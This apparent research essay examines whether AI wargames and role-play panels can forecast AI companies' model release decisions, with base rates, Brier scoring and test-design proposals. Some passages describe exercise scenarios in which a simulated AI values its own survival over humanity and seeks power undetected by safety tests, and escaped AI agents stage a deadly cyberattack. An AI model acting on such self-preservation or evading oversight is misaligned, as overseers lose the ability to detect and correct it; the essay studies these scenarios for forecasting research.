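| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 90.5% on a hacking test before the cuts | Moonshot | Scrutiny of K3 | Added safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Problems with GPT-6.1 | OpenAI | Aftermath of the dropped release | Added safeguards |

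Where the table names only a company, outsiders do not know exactly who made the decision. The table lists competition where no more specific pressure stands out, but competition was surely present in most of the other cases.

Companies chose release with added safeguards in five of twelve cases (42%), full release in three (25%), limited release in two (17%), and delay and withholding in one each (8%). Someone who always predicted added safeguards would have been right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five options. An exercise has to predict decisions better than this to be worth running.

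A forecaster could instead use the five base rates as probabilities. If future decisions followed the same pattern, the average Brier score would be one minus the sum of the squared base rates:

1 − (0.42² + 0.25² + 0.17² + 0.08² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.72.

Giving every option 20% would score 0.80, so the base rates are only slightly better than guessing with no information. Even this overstates their accuracy, because they come from the same twelve decisions they are scored on. The decisions vary so much that a method that could tell the cases apart could score much better than the base rates.

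With only twelve cases, the labels matter a lot. If full release and release with added safeguards were one category, someone who always predicted that category would be right in eight of the twelve cases, or 67%. The table leaves out Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 because it concerned new advanced models in general. Including it would double the number of delays.

### The decisions that nobody hears about

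A bigger problem is that the table contains only decisions that became public. Launches are always public, but outsiders usually don't find out when a company quietly spends two more months on tests or drops a model it never announced. Anthropic, for instance, had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, but this became widely known only after ChatGPT had made such products famous. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra became public soon after it was made, perhaps because the Wall Street Journal got the story.

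Even a few unreported cases would change the base rates. If companies had delayed five more releases without anyone reporting it, delay would account for six of 17 decisions (35%) and overtake added safeguards (29%). A panel that voted for delay would then look too cautious compared with the published record, even though its choice was quite realistic.

The list also omits routine decisions. Companies have released many models that reached no worrying threshold, and hardly anyone wrote about those choices. Including them would raise the base rate of full release. They matter less here because exercises about dangerous capabilities aren't designed to forecast them. But companies decide for themselves which decisions are routine, so if a company tests a model badly and finds nothing, its decision never appears on a list like this.

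### Which pressures seem to matter

The safety frameworks fit the decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent well, both of which depended on a biological threshold. But neither of the two limited releases followed from a rule. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a danger that its policy did not cover, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. A forecaster who relied only on the published frameworks would have missed both restrictions, which are the decisions that an organiser of an exercise about hacking would most want to predict.

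Government pressure had the clearest effect. No other pressure in the record forced a company to reverse a release within days, and the reversal seems to have influenced a second company's decision two weeks later. But this all happened in a single month, under an administration that was improvising its policy, so it may not be a stable pattern.

The influence of rivals is harder to measure because companies nearly always had rivals when they made these decisions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when the model was a larger jump than most earlier releases, and sold a safeguarded version to everyone once OpenAI had models with comparable hacking skills. Competition could explain the change, but so could two months of work on safeguards. Moonshot's scores are more direct evidence of a rival's influence, although the company has not said it used DeepSeek's result as a limit.

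Companies may hold models back mainly when waiting does little harm to their business. In the three cases where a company did so without an official request, OpenAI had no product that depended on GPT-2, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview itself and had another model on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before it dropped GPT-6.1. Three cases cannot establish this, and the danger also looked unusually new or vivid in each of them. Still, a dossier could easily describe the company's commercial position, including what it already has on sale, how old that is and how far ahead of its rivals the company thinks it is.

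Most of what outsiders know about these pressures comes from people who have a reason to slant their accounts. Unhappy employees described the rush to release GPT-4o, an unnamed official described Anthropic's refusal to pause, and the companies explained their own restraint. An organiser who bases role briefs on these accounts will repeat any mistakes in them, and players may still predict a company's decision correctly from a wrong explanation of why it was made.

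## What players decide in AI exercises, compared with the companies' decisions

Researchers had been running exercises about AI for years before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Ten of the twelve release decisions from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2 Astra date from that month or later, so a forecaster could have used what players did to predict what companies would do. Few of the exercises make this easy, because in many the players are government officials, and those with company players mostly concern AI far more powerful than the models companies have had to decide about so far.

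### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, which represents about two years, each team writes down two policy actions, such as recruiting researchers or signing a treaty, and decides which AI research to pursue. The teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

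The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed took place between September 2020 and July 2024. The players included students, insurers, academics and think-tank staff. Four games were for AI companies: two in 2021, one in 2022 and one in 2023. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

The company teams behaved much the same way from game to game. When research was public, they almost always raced one another. They told governments that AI safety was important, but they tended to leave safety work until the last minute, and some secretly continued research they had signed a treaty to stop. The most advanced AI in the games was a system with effects as great as those of farming or the steam engine. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy it whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no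 team ever did.

That question is the closest the game comes to a release decision, and the players chose to deploy every time. This is surprising because these players might be expected to err on the side of caution. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, and other groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth from people with similar interests.

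The rules probably explain part of this. Teams have victory conditions, and the game ends soon after the most advanced AI arrives, so a team that waits may never get another turn. A real company that postpones a launch can try again in a few weeks. The facilitator also rolls dice to decide whether the deployed system is safe, and after four hours some players may deploy just to see the result.

Some of the other findings follow even more directly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they report that governments usually fall behind. Similarly, an American team that tries to nationalise a company must pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, and nationalisation is rarer in America than in China. These assumptions may well be right, but they are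 forecasts by the designers, not the players. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, to show players how quickly things might change, and the faster pace proved more accurate than their own estimates.

Facilitators completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the paper, three facilitators used the forms and their memories to list what they each thought had recurred, then grouped their answers. The same three had helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth colleague, who led the discussion. They acknowledge these limits. A facilitator would probably remember a team that refused to deploy, so the finding that none did is fairly believable. Most of the other findings are that something happened "often" or "usually", which can't be converted into probabilities.

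The paper also does not report the four AI-company games separately. Those games would have been the most useful to a forecaster, who could have checked whether people who work at an AI company play its leaders differently than students do.

### How a role brief changed the ending

The AI Futures Project, a research group, runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its forecast of how superhuman AI could arrive by the end of 2027. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played everybody who works on AI safety, and Adler played the AI itself. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI improved at the forecast's pace. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

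Another participant played two sessions with different starting assumptions. In the first, the American government was very worried about AI and unusually competent. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily.

The participant thinks the endings differed because the United States had more computing power and influence. When the Americans wanted a pause, China was glad to accept almost any deal, because otherwise it would probably lose the race. When China wanted one, it had nothing to offer an American government that expected to win. This makes sense, but the two sessions were not a controlled experiment. The AI's goals were partly a matter of chance, and another person at the second session thought China could have bargained harder. Still, the organisers changed which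 government was cautious and got the opposite ending, much as Armstrong changed one resolution in the Panalba brief and got different decisions from the boards.

The second session has another problem for forecasting companies' decisions. Its company players acted roughly as everyone expected real companies to act, so their moves mostly reflected opinions they already held, although the other teams could still push them into something unexpected. The companies' safety tests also failed to detect that the AI was seeking power, so their leaders never had to decide what to do about a bad result, a decision OpenAI's leaders faced with GPT-6.1 Astra.

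Exercises in which players follow the timetable in *AI 2027* are also somewhat circular, because earlier wargames helped inform that forecast. This is according to a summary quoted by Manuel, who shared *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A session that ends as the forecast does is therefore weak confirmation of it.

As in Intelligence Rising, a lot depends on who runs the game. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played an AI Futures wargame wished the results of players' more creative strategies did not depend on the game master's quick decisions. The participant who played twice could not say who else was there because the session followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it or who attended. The rule helps officials and company staff speak freely, but outsiders have a harder time judging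 whether the players resembled the people they played.

### Exercises in which players are the government

RAND has run the largest series of AI exercises. Girven, who works on it, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In a typical two-hour session, 10 to 16 people play the US president's most senior national security advisers. They respond to a crisis, learn that it has changed, usually for the worse, and respond again. Since they play a government, their choices are best compared with what governments have done.

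*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has already built it and asks the government for support. Players often favoured more investment, looser energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about China wanted to speed up American AI, while those who worried more about safety wanted an understanding with China.

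Eight months after RAND published those findings, the American government put an unusually capable model from Anthropic, a leading company, under export controls. A forecaster who had expected the government to be as helpful as the players would have been badly wrong. But Anthropic had reportedly refused a request to pause, and officials had heard that users could get around the model's safeguards. The script included neither complication, and the company in it had asked for help.

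*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of an exercise about a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week after the attack, players learn that it was carried out by AI agents that nobody controls and that have spread around the world. Before learning this, players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help with containment if an AI had escaped. They could hardly do both, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack and to shut down particular machines with the help of the companies that made them.

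The players had a disaster to respond to, but the real government acted in June 2026 without one. The sessions also assumed that the heads of several departments would meet and advise the president, but in reality no other agency reviewed the Commerce Department's order. The exercise could still be a good guide to a meeting of the president's advisers, but this decision never went through one. Some players in the *Two Moonshots* sessions did recommend measures that bypassed the government's usual procedures. They wanted to move fast because they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, not to restrict an American company.

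RAND's notetakers recorded the issues that players discussed, the abilities they wanted the government to have and the plans they thought it should prepare. These notes suit RAND's purpose, but they are hard to score as predictions. For example, Shenk and colleagues report that players in the ten pandemic sessions gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance. Those players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models, so their discussion can't be scored as a correct or incorrect prediction of the government's decision to do so in June 2026.

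The four *Robot Insurgency* sessions could have helped show whether analysts are good substitutes for officials. Current and former officials filled every seat in the last session but only one of twelve in the third, where the rest were analysts. With a list of each group's final recommendations, a forecaster could have begun to compare them, though only roughly, because the organisers made small changes to the scenario between sessions.

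*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, one each with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 players acted as a cabinet whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company the country had invested in. The players also had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks.

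The American government depended less on the developer in June because a second company had brought it a complaint, though that company may have had its own reasons to complain. To make an exercise about government action more realistic, an organiser could add a company that reports a rival's weaknesses to officials.

A few other exercises involve companies more directly. Georgia Tech had faculty members represent governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in a half-day exercise with simulated biological threats and cyberattacks. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to make recommendations for businesses,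 including that AI developers write down the case that a system is safe and set up formal ways for staff to raise concerns. A forecaster can learn little from this advice about what someone playing a chief executive would choose.

### What the companies rehearse

AI companies run their own exercises, with players whom outsiders would struggle to recruit. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

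In these exercises, as Curi describes them, the companies rehearse the aftermath of a disaster, not the decision to release a model. The executives expect the public and politicians to turn against them, and the planning is mainly about how to educate members of Congress quickly, so the companies are using the exercises partly to anticipate what politicians will decide. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios", which could include release decisions. Anthropic declined to comment.

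Many of the industry's leading researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, according to Curi, although OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Their companies have kept releasing models, a little like the company teams in Intelligence Rising, who talked about the dangers and deployed anyway. An executive could reply that each release has its own safeguards and that someone else's model might cause a disaster.

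### Matches and misses

In March 2025, Gruetzemacher, one of the game's designers, told Axios that the race in the game was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that this was "exactly what we're seeing right now". This is an informal claim that the game matched events. Neither the Intelligence Rising paper nor RAND's published findings forecast a named company's decision, with a date and a list of options, so they can only be compared with actual events by theme.

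| Theme | In the exercises | On the record | Result | Exercise first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Companies almost always raced when research was public | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week, before a fixed launch date | Match | Most games, but not the written findings |
| Delay over safety | No Intelligence Rising team delayed its most advanced AI | From May 2025, companies released nine of ten models in some form; OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | Nine matches, one miss | Yes |
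| Limited release | Not among the recurring choices in Intelligence Rising | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 | Untestable | Yes |
| Deals with government | American companies usually sided with Washington, often for something in return | OpenAI accepted a limited launch; Anthropic promised to show officials future models | Match | Yes |
| State intervention | American players seldom took control of a company, and usually late | The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models | Miss | Yes |
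| Pausing | Some players paused development | OpenAI paused training; Anthropic paused general releases | Match | Yes |
| Agreements to slow down | Rare, and somebody usually broke them | None of the twelve decisions involved one | Untestable | Not applicable |

Players raced and so did the companies, but this is weak evidence that the exercises predict companies' decisions, because hardly anyone doubted that AI companies would compete. The facilitators also wrote up their findings in 2024, after GPT-4o's launch, so the news may have influenced how they remembered the games.

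A more specific finding is that companies in the games stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. This finding is less useful because it is hard to check against real companies. Facilitators see every secret action in a game, but outsiders learn about a real company's internal decisions mostly from leaks and from what the company chooses to publish. The hurried tests of GPT-4o fit the finding, but Anthropic's 24-hour review before its staff could widely use an early version of Mythos Preview conflicts with it. Two cases are too few to show which behavior is more typical.

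The result on delay is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone read the Intelligence Rising paper when it came out in February 2025 and predicted from then on that companies would always release their models. They would have been right nine times out of ten, or seven if a limited release does not count. But they could have made the same prediction without any exercise, because companies usually release what they build. The record is also skewed toward releases, because many delays, unlike launches, are not made public.

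Even the one miss is hard to interpret because each turn covers so much time. Customers waited seven weeks for GPT-6.2 after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, about two months for a public version of Mythos, and nine months for the full GPT-2. All three waits would fit inside a single two-year turn of Intelligence Rising, where each company would appear to have deployed its model. Players who agree to deploy "this turn" have not said whether they would launch immediately or after another month of tests, which company leaders often argue about.

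Companies chose limited release in two of the ten decisions since May 2025, but it does not appear in the Intelligence Rising findings. Players could have written it down as a policy action, so some may have chosen it without the facilitators treating it as a pattern. In one AI Futures session, the public had no access to the most advanced model for part of the game, while that model ran on nearly half of the world's computing power. This loosely resembles the case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used heavily while most outsiders waited. But the participants do not explain why the company in the game withheld its model, so the similarity may be superficial.

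In Shamir and colleagues' exercise, European officials discussed restricting access to the model. RAND published the findings on 1 July 2026, after both limited releases, so the players may have got the idea from the news. In the exercise's second turn, another developer published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, which made restrictions on the first model much less useful. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later in July. The organisers, rather than the players, deserve credit for the resemblance, which is only partial because K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking.

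The games were right that governments mostly react to problems after they appear, but wrong about how the American government would react. When American players did try to control a company, they usually formed a partnership with it near the end of the game, and the company often kept the final say over deployment. The Commerce Department instead imposed export controls on a company without its agreement, while AI was still well short of the game's final stage.

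In early 2025, when the new administration was showing less interest in AI safety, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the prospects for responsible development looked poor. Fifteen months later, however, the same administration intervened over a model's safeguards. The finding that changes of power matter is broad enough to fit both events, so it is little help in predicting either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so results that depend on how someone plays the White House warrant caution.

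The match between the games and the companies' actual decisions is more impressive for deals with government. In the games, American companies usually cooperated with Washington but often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. The facilitators had described this pattern before OpenAI limited its launch and Anthropic promised to show officials its future models. Both decisions fit the pattern, although they were not independent of each other.

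The players may have anticipated the companies' pauses better than the people who ran the game. No team refused to deploy a finished system, but some players stopped development before they reached one, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic", but dismissing it as unrealistic would have been a mistake, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the autumn of 2026. Neither company's pause was the same as what the players did, and the paper does not give the number of games with a pause, so a forecaster could not have worked out the odds of one.

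Agreements to slow down are harder to compare with the companies' decisions, because none of the twelve release decisions rested on an agreement between companies. Few games produced an agreement either. When players did reach one, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and at least one team with significant research capacity usually decided to cheat. The closest real case is Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 promise to pause training if necessary. That resembles a player backing out under pressure from rivals, but Anthropic had made the promise alone and announced the change publicly, while the players cheated in secret.

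## How to test an exercise as a forecast of a release decision

Past AI exercises allow only loose comparisons with what companies did, because nobody wrote down beforehand which option a company would choose. A proper test would have many panels play a decision that a company has not yet made, seal their votes, and score them after the company acts. Green suggested something similar in 2005, calling for more research on conflicts that were still unresolved. Forecasters in other fields already work this way. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), AI models and two groups of people predicted how well live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would do, before the fundraising results were known.

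### Fixing the question

The organiser first writes down the options, the evidence that would count as each one, and a deadline. An odd rule about what counts can spoil a forecast. In early June 2026, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events, were betting on whether Anthropic would release "a model called Mythos" to the public. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, for a small group. That day, the price of a bet on a public Mythos by 1 August fell from 92% to 10%, according to Octagon's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026), a market summary that appears to be machine-written.

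The traders had probably expected Anthropic to release the new model to the public, and it did, but under another name. Kalshi's rule made the answer no, which gives a 92% forecast of "yes" a Brier score of about 1.69, on a scale from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Polymarket, a rival market, also counted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class", according to the market tracker Struct, so the same forecast could have scored about 0.01 there.

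*Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a single Anthropic announcement on 1 September made one Kalshi market pay out and left another open. The rules can also contain mistakes. The version on Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* lists OpenAI as the source for checking what Anthropic has released.

A question for panels should therefore describe the model by its abilities, not its name, and state which version counts. The June launch was a release with added safeguards if the organiser scores the widest access the company offers by the deadline, but a limited release if the organiser scores the version with the fewest safeguards. Either rule works if the organiser chooses it before the panels meet.

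Headlines are a poor way to settle the outcome. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing down. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported a delay to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a delay to a release, and Eadicicco reported a pause in general releases. The essay mentions more than one delay. A passage in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the six weeks as a delay to pretraining. In another passage, which Johnson quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. If an exercise had asked its panels whether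 Anthropic would "delay its next model", it would now be unclear which delay the question meant.

It is safer to name one official source in advance and keep a copy of the relevant passage. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) used this approach for the questions its AI agents wrote. Each outcome came from the first official publication, with a link and a quotation, and numerical results were read twice.

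Even a clear announcement may not fit the options. Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how well each option in his eight conflicts matched what had happened. In three of the conflicts, no option got a median rating of 10, and the raters agreed only modestly. In the supermarket case, Green first counted an option that read "either A or B" as right and later as half right, which cut the game theorists' hit rate on that case from 31% to 23%. An organiser can find such problems early by asking two people to apply the draft rules separately to the twelve release decisions already on record, and can then rewrite any rule on which they disagree.

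### Running the panels and sealing the votes

Anthropic's pause on general releases would make a good first test, since the company still has to decide when and on what terms to end it. The organiser would write a dossier from what is known on a fixed date, give every panel the same role briefs, and keep each panel from knowing how the others voted. Players would leave their phones outside, because if they saw a betting market's odds, the panel would just copy them.

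After the vote, each player should also say privately how likely the real company is to choose each option. This takes five minutes and measures what players expect the company to do, which the vote doesn't. Contact Energy's executives, who role-played their rivals and then ignored the result, would have given different forecasts in their votes and their private answers. If the private answers prove more accurate, players learn something from the exercise but also know where it was unrealistic.

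The organiser then turns the votes into probabilities using a rule chosen beforehand. The simplest rule uses the share of panels that chose each option, but it gives 0% to any option no panel chose and 100% to a unanimous choice. Brier (1950) warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a weather forecaster who gives only probabilities of zero and one, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself". Adding one imaginary vote for each option avoids the problem. Twenty unanimous panels would then give the chosen option 84% and each of the other four 4%.

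Next, the organiser gives the file to somebody outside the project or publishes its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI umpires in a scripted exercise, used a similar approach. It lists predictions that the researchers wrote before seeing any results and scores each one, but those predictions were about the experiment itself, not events outside it.

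### What the panels have to beat

A panel's score means little unless other forecasters answer the same question on the same day. One group should be experts who read the dossier and give probabilities without any formal method. This group should include people who follow the company closely, since Green and Armstrong never compared role-play with forecasts from such people. A second group of experts should forecast from precedents, using structured analogies. The organiser should also score the base rate as a forecast, and must publish the list of past decisions used to calculate it.

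The exercise can also be compared with a forecast from an AI model, which takes little effort to produce. In the Kickstarter tournament, neither pooled human forecasts nor teams of people and AI beat the best single model. The organiser would have to keep the model from seeing betting prices, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* did by blocking prediction-market sites.

Betting markets may be the hardest forecasts for an exercise to beat, partly because some traders may have inside information. Kalshi's rules ban such people from trading, but Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on what they knew. Bets on one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. If insiders are trading, the price may reflect a decision the company has already made, and no panel working from public information could match it.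 Losing to such a market would not mean that role-play fails, although anyone who only wants a forecast would then be better off using the market price than running an exercise. A market also needs a question that traders care about, and most traders bet on names and dates, not on whether a company will add safeguards.

### Scoring one decision

For a question with several options, the Brier score is

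B = Σ (fₖ − oₖ)²

where fₖ is the probability that the forecast gave to option k, and oₖ is 1 for the option the company chose and 0 for the others. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out that a simpler version for yes-or-no questions gives scores half as large, so nobody should compare numbers from the two.

Here is an invented example. Twenty panels play a decision about a new model. One votes for full release, five for added safeguards, ten for limited release, three for delay and one for withholding. Taken as probabilities, those votes are 5%, 25%, 50%, 15% and 5%. In this invented world, the base rates for the same options are 20%, 60%, 10%, 5% and 5%. If the company limits release, the panels score

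0.05² + 0.25² + (0.50 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.34.

The table gives the score of each forecast for every decision the company might make. Lower is better.

| What the company does | Panels | Base rate | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1.24 | 1.015 | 0.80 |
| Added safeguards | 0.84 | 0.215 | 0.80 |
| Limited release | 0.34 | 1.215 | 0.80 |
| Delay | 1.04 | 1.315 | 0.80 |
| Withholding | 1.24 | 1.315 | 0.80 |

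The panels do far better than the base rate if the company limits release, and far worse if it adds safeguards, as companies usually do. If panels voted like this about every model while companies kept choosing at the base rates, the panels would average 0.90 and the base rate would average 0.585. The panels' average would be worse than that from giving every option equal odds.

An exercise can therefore beat the base rate only if its forecasts differ from it in the right cases. If the company could only add safeguards or limit release, panels that split this way would beat the base rate only if the company limited release in more than five of every twelve such cases. When a company does what companies usually do, panels can gain only a little, by giving that decision a slightly higher probability. They can gain much more on unusual decisions, such as the delay that CBS News' *OpenAI holds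 off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September 2026. Delay made up only 8% of the decisions on record, so panels that had given it even a 40% chance would have been useful.

Brier had made the same point about rain. In an example with ten forecasts, it rained three times. Somebody who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, while the real forecasters, who varied their forecasts with the weather, scored 0.19. A skill score puts this in one number:

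skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ base rate's Brier score).

Brier's forecasters have a skill score of 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the base rate. The organiser should average the Brier scores across decisions before calculating skill, because averaging the skill scores can make panels that beat the base rate overall look worse than it. In the invented example, the panels' skill is 0.72 if the company limits release and −2.91 if it adds safeguards, an average of −1.09. But if each case happened once, the panels' average Brier score would be 0.59 against the base rate's 0.715, a skill of about 0.17.

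The Brier score gives no credit for a near miss. A panel that votes for limited release is closer to the truth if the company adds safeguards than if it releases the model with none. *Verification Statistics for Probabilistic Forecasts*, from the Developmental Testbed Center, an American weather-forecasting centre, describes an alternative, the ranked probability score. It suits options that run in order, as the release options roughly do from open to closed. An organiser could report both scores, but should name the main one before seeing the results.

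### How many decisions the test needs

In Green's data, unaided opinion was right about 30% of the time and role-play about 60%. To tell those hit rates apart, an organiser needs roughly this many independent decisions:

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.3 and p₁ is 0.6. Setting z₁ to 1.645 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% in a one-sided test, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 15.1, which rounds up to 16 decisions. This is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 17, of which the panels must get at least nine right.

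Seven of the twelve decisions on record date from April to November 2026. At that pace, 16 more would take about a year and a half, which is feasible. But 30% is a low standard, since always predicting added safeguards would have been right in 42% of the recorded cases. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 42% takes about 47 decisions, or more than four years at the same pace. By then, the companies, their policies and the models would all have changed.

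If role-play is as good as its supporters hope, the test could be short. In Green's study, the most common vote among the groups was right in seven of eight conflicts. If AI panels did that well, nine decisions would probably be enough to show that they beat 42%, and the study could finish within a year. A modest advantage would take much longer to establish. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that in a 50-question tournament, a perfect forecaster would lose to a somewhat noisier one 24% of the time.

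Running more panels on each decision helps less than one might think, because panels with the same dossier tend to be right or wrong together. The effective number of forecasts is about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of forecasts, m is the average number per decision, and ρ is the correlation between forecasts of the same decision. Green had 105 role-play forecasts of eight conflicts, or about 13 for each. If ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as about 15 independent forecasts. The 0.5 is an assumption, and perhaps a harsh one. The spread of hit rates across Green's conflicts points to something nearer 0.1, which would make the effective number about 45, but eight conflicts are too few to estimate the correlation well.

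The correlation between panels, ρ, affects how much of the budget should go on repeat sessions. Running twenty panels for each of 16 decisions would take 320 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising in nearly four years. Their games lasted half a day, while a review panel can finish in an hour or so, but 320 is still a lot. If ρ is 0.5, five panels per decision would be equivalent to about 27 independent forecasts across all 16 decisions, and twenty would be equivalent to about 30, so three-quarters of the sessions would add almost nothing. If ρ is 0.1, the figures are 57 and 110, so the extra sessions are more useful. Five panels also give coarse probabilities, in steps of 20 percentage points. Ten per decision seems a sensible compromise until somebody has measured the correlation.

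The formula for 16 decisions also assumes that one decision does not affect the next. OpenAI accepted a limited launch for GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic's clash with the government, so those two cases probably provide less evidence than two independent ones. An organiser should draw the decisions from several companies and from as long a period as the budget allows.

### A cheaper test of direction

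Researchers can get results sooner by testing whether exercises correctly predict the direction of an effect. They change one fact in the dossier or role briefs, randomly assign panels to the original or changed version, and compare the votes. The changed fact might be a rival's launch, a duty to consider everyone the model affects, or a named executive who must personally answer for any harm. It should appear among other information, since players who guess what the study is about may change how they act.

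Wargamers already have designs for testing two factors at once. Lamparth and colleagues randomly assigned each human team to one of four scenarios, in which the AI weapon's accuracy and the crew's training were each either high or low. Every team counts in both comparisons, so 48 teams can test two factors about as well as they could test one. A release study could similarly vary whether a rival has launched and what duty the board has.

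The number of panels needed depends on the size of the effect. In the Panalba role-play, a different duty and a fuller loss table cut the share of boards that fought the ban from 76% to 23%. Roughly ten panels per version could detect an effect that large, while a drop from 80% to 50% would take about 31. But the organiser can hold these sessions at any time, so the study doesn't have to wait for companies to act.

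Checking the result against real companies is harder. Suppose panels restrict a model less often after a rival's launch. The researcher would record this as a prediction, then see whether companies do the same over the following year. But rivals' launches aren't assigned at random, and companies that release after a rival may restrict less because they had more time to build safeguards. Predicting the direction of one effect correctly is also weak evidence, because guessing would be right half the time. Guessing would get five out of five right only about 3% of the time, so the study should test at least five factors and publish all the results, including failed predictions.

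Investors' reactions would be a good factor to vary between panels, because they vary in reality and people may be wrong about them. In most role briefs, the chief executive would probably read that a delay costs money. Amodei also called Anthropic's delays costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the essay. Half the panels could read that investors had reacted well to the last delay, and the other half that they had reacted badly.

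The researcher should also give both versions of the dossier to people who read it alone and vote without meeting. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum similarly compared the results of an experimental wargame about nuclear weapons with those of a survey experiment. If changing a fact changes the votes of solitary readers as much as those of panels, a questionnaire is enough to find the direction of the effect, and it costs far less than an exercise.

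### Secrecy, leaks and changes of course

Companies usually publish their test results on launch day, after they have decided to release the model. An organiser without a company's help therefore has to build the players' dossier from rumours, earlier models and public statements. The exercise can still fairly test whether outsiders can forecast releases this way. But a wrong forecast may only mean that the dossier was wrong, so the exercise is a poor test of whether players decide as company leaders do.

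If their contracts allowed it, outside evaluators might help by checking the dossier before play, or at least by saying afterwards how close it came to what the leaders had seen. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. A company that takes part should also commit in advance to sharing a run of consecutive decisions, including those about any model it later drops. Otherwise it could share only the launches that make it look careful, and the delays that outsiders never hear about would be missing again.

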